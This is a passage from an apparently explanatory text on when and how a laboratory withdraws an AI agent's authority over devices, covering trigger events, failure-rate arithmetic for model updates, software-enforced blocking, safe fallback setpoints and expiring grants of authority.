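| New sample, solvent or reaction | The safe range may have moved | Sort the commands again and reset the limits |
| New, repaired or relocated device | The same setpoint may have a different effect | Test with water or another harmless material |
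| Driver or firmware update | Commands or units may have changed | Compare the command list with the old one |
| Readings outside the tested range | The agent has no record there | Have a person find out why |
| A tripped interlock or an unexplained serious error | The fault may still be there | Find the cause |
| Nobody trained is on call | No one can take over | Restore the cover |

The laboratory doesn't need to withdraw all of an agent's authority at once. A new stirrer is a reason to review the stirring and heating commands, but not the lamp commands. One serious error that nobody can explain should be enough to withdraw the agent's authority over an action, even after thousands of successes.

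Model updates are the hardest case because they are so frequent. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day completes about 3,600 in six months. If the laboratory changes the model twice a year and restarts the count each time, even a perfect record can't show that the failure rate is much below 1 in 1,200. Rerunning old decisions with the new model helps, but it doesn't show how that model would respond to its own mistakes. The laboratory can instead keep an older model for as long as the supplier offers it, or have the agent write a program and freeze the program. For tasks that need a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a frozen program or a good interlock is more realistic.

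Software should enforce the withdrawal of authority. It can store the model version, driver version, device and sample for which authority was granted, compare them with the current ones before each run, and block write access if any differ. A supplier's overnight update would then stop the agent from acting even if nobody in the laboratory knew about it. Helleckes and colleagues similarly want enforced human checkpoints whenever measurements leave the expected range.

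Blocking the agent leaves the heater at its last setpoint, so the laboratory should decide beforehand what happens next. For example, ordinary software could lower the setpoint to 20 °C, keep the stirrer and coolant running, and call the person on duty.

Every grant of authority should also expire, perhaps after three months, so that somebody has to review the record again. The review may justify giving the agent more authority. For example, a laboratory might have spent about €9,000 checking 3,000 heater requests at €3 each and found none harmful, with reviewers who caught errors planted to test their attention. Moving those requests to pre-approved limits would let the reviewers spend their time on commands that could still ruin a batch.
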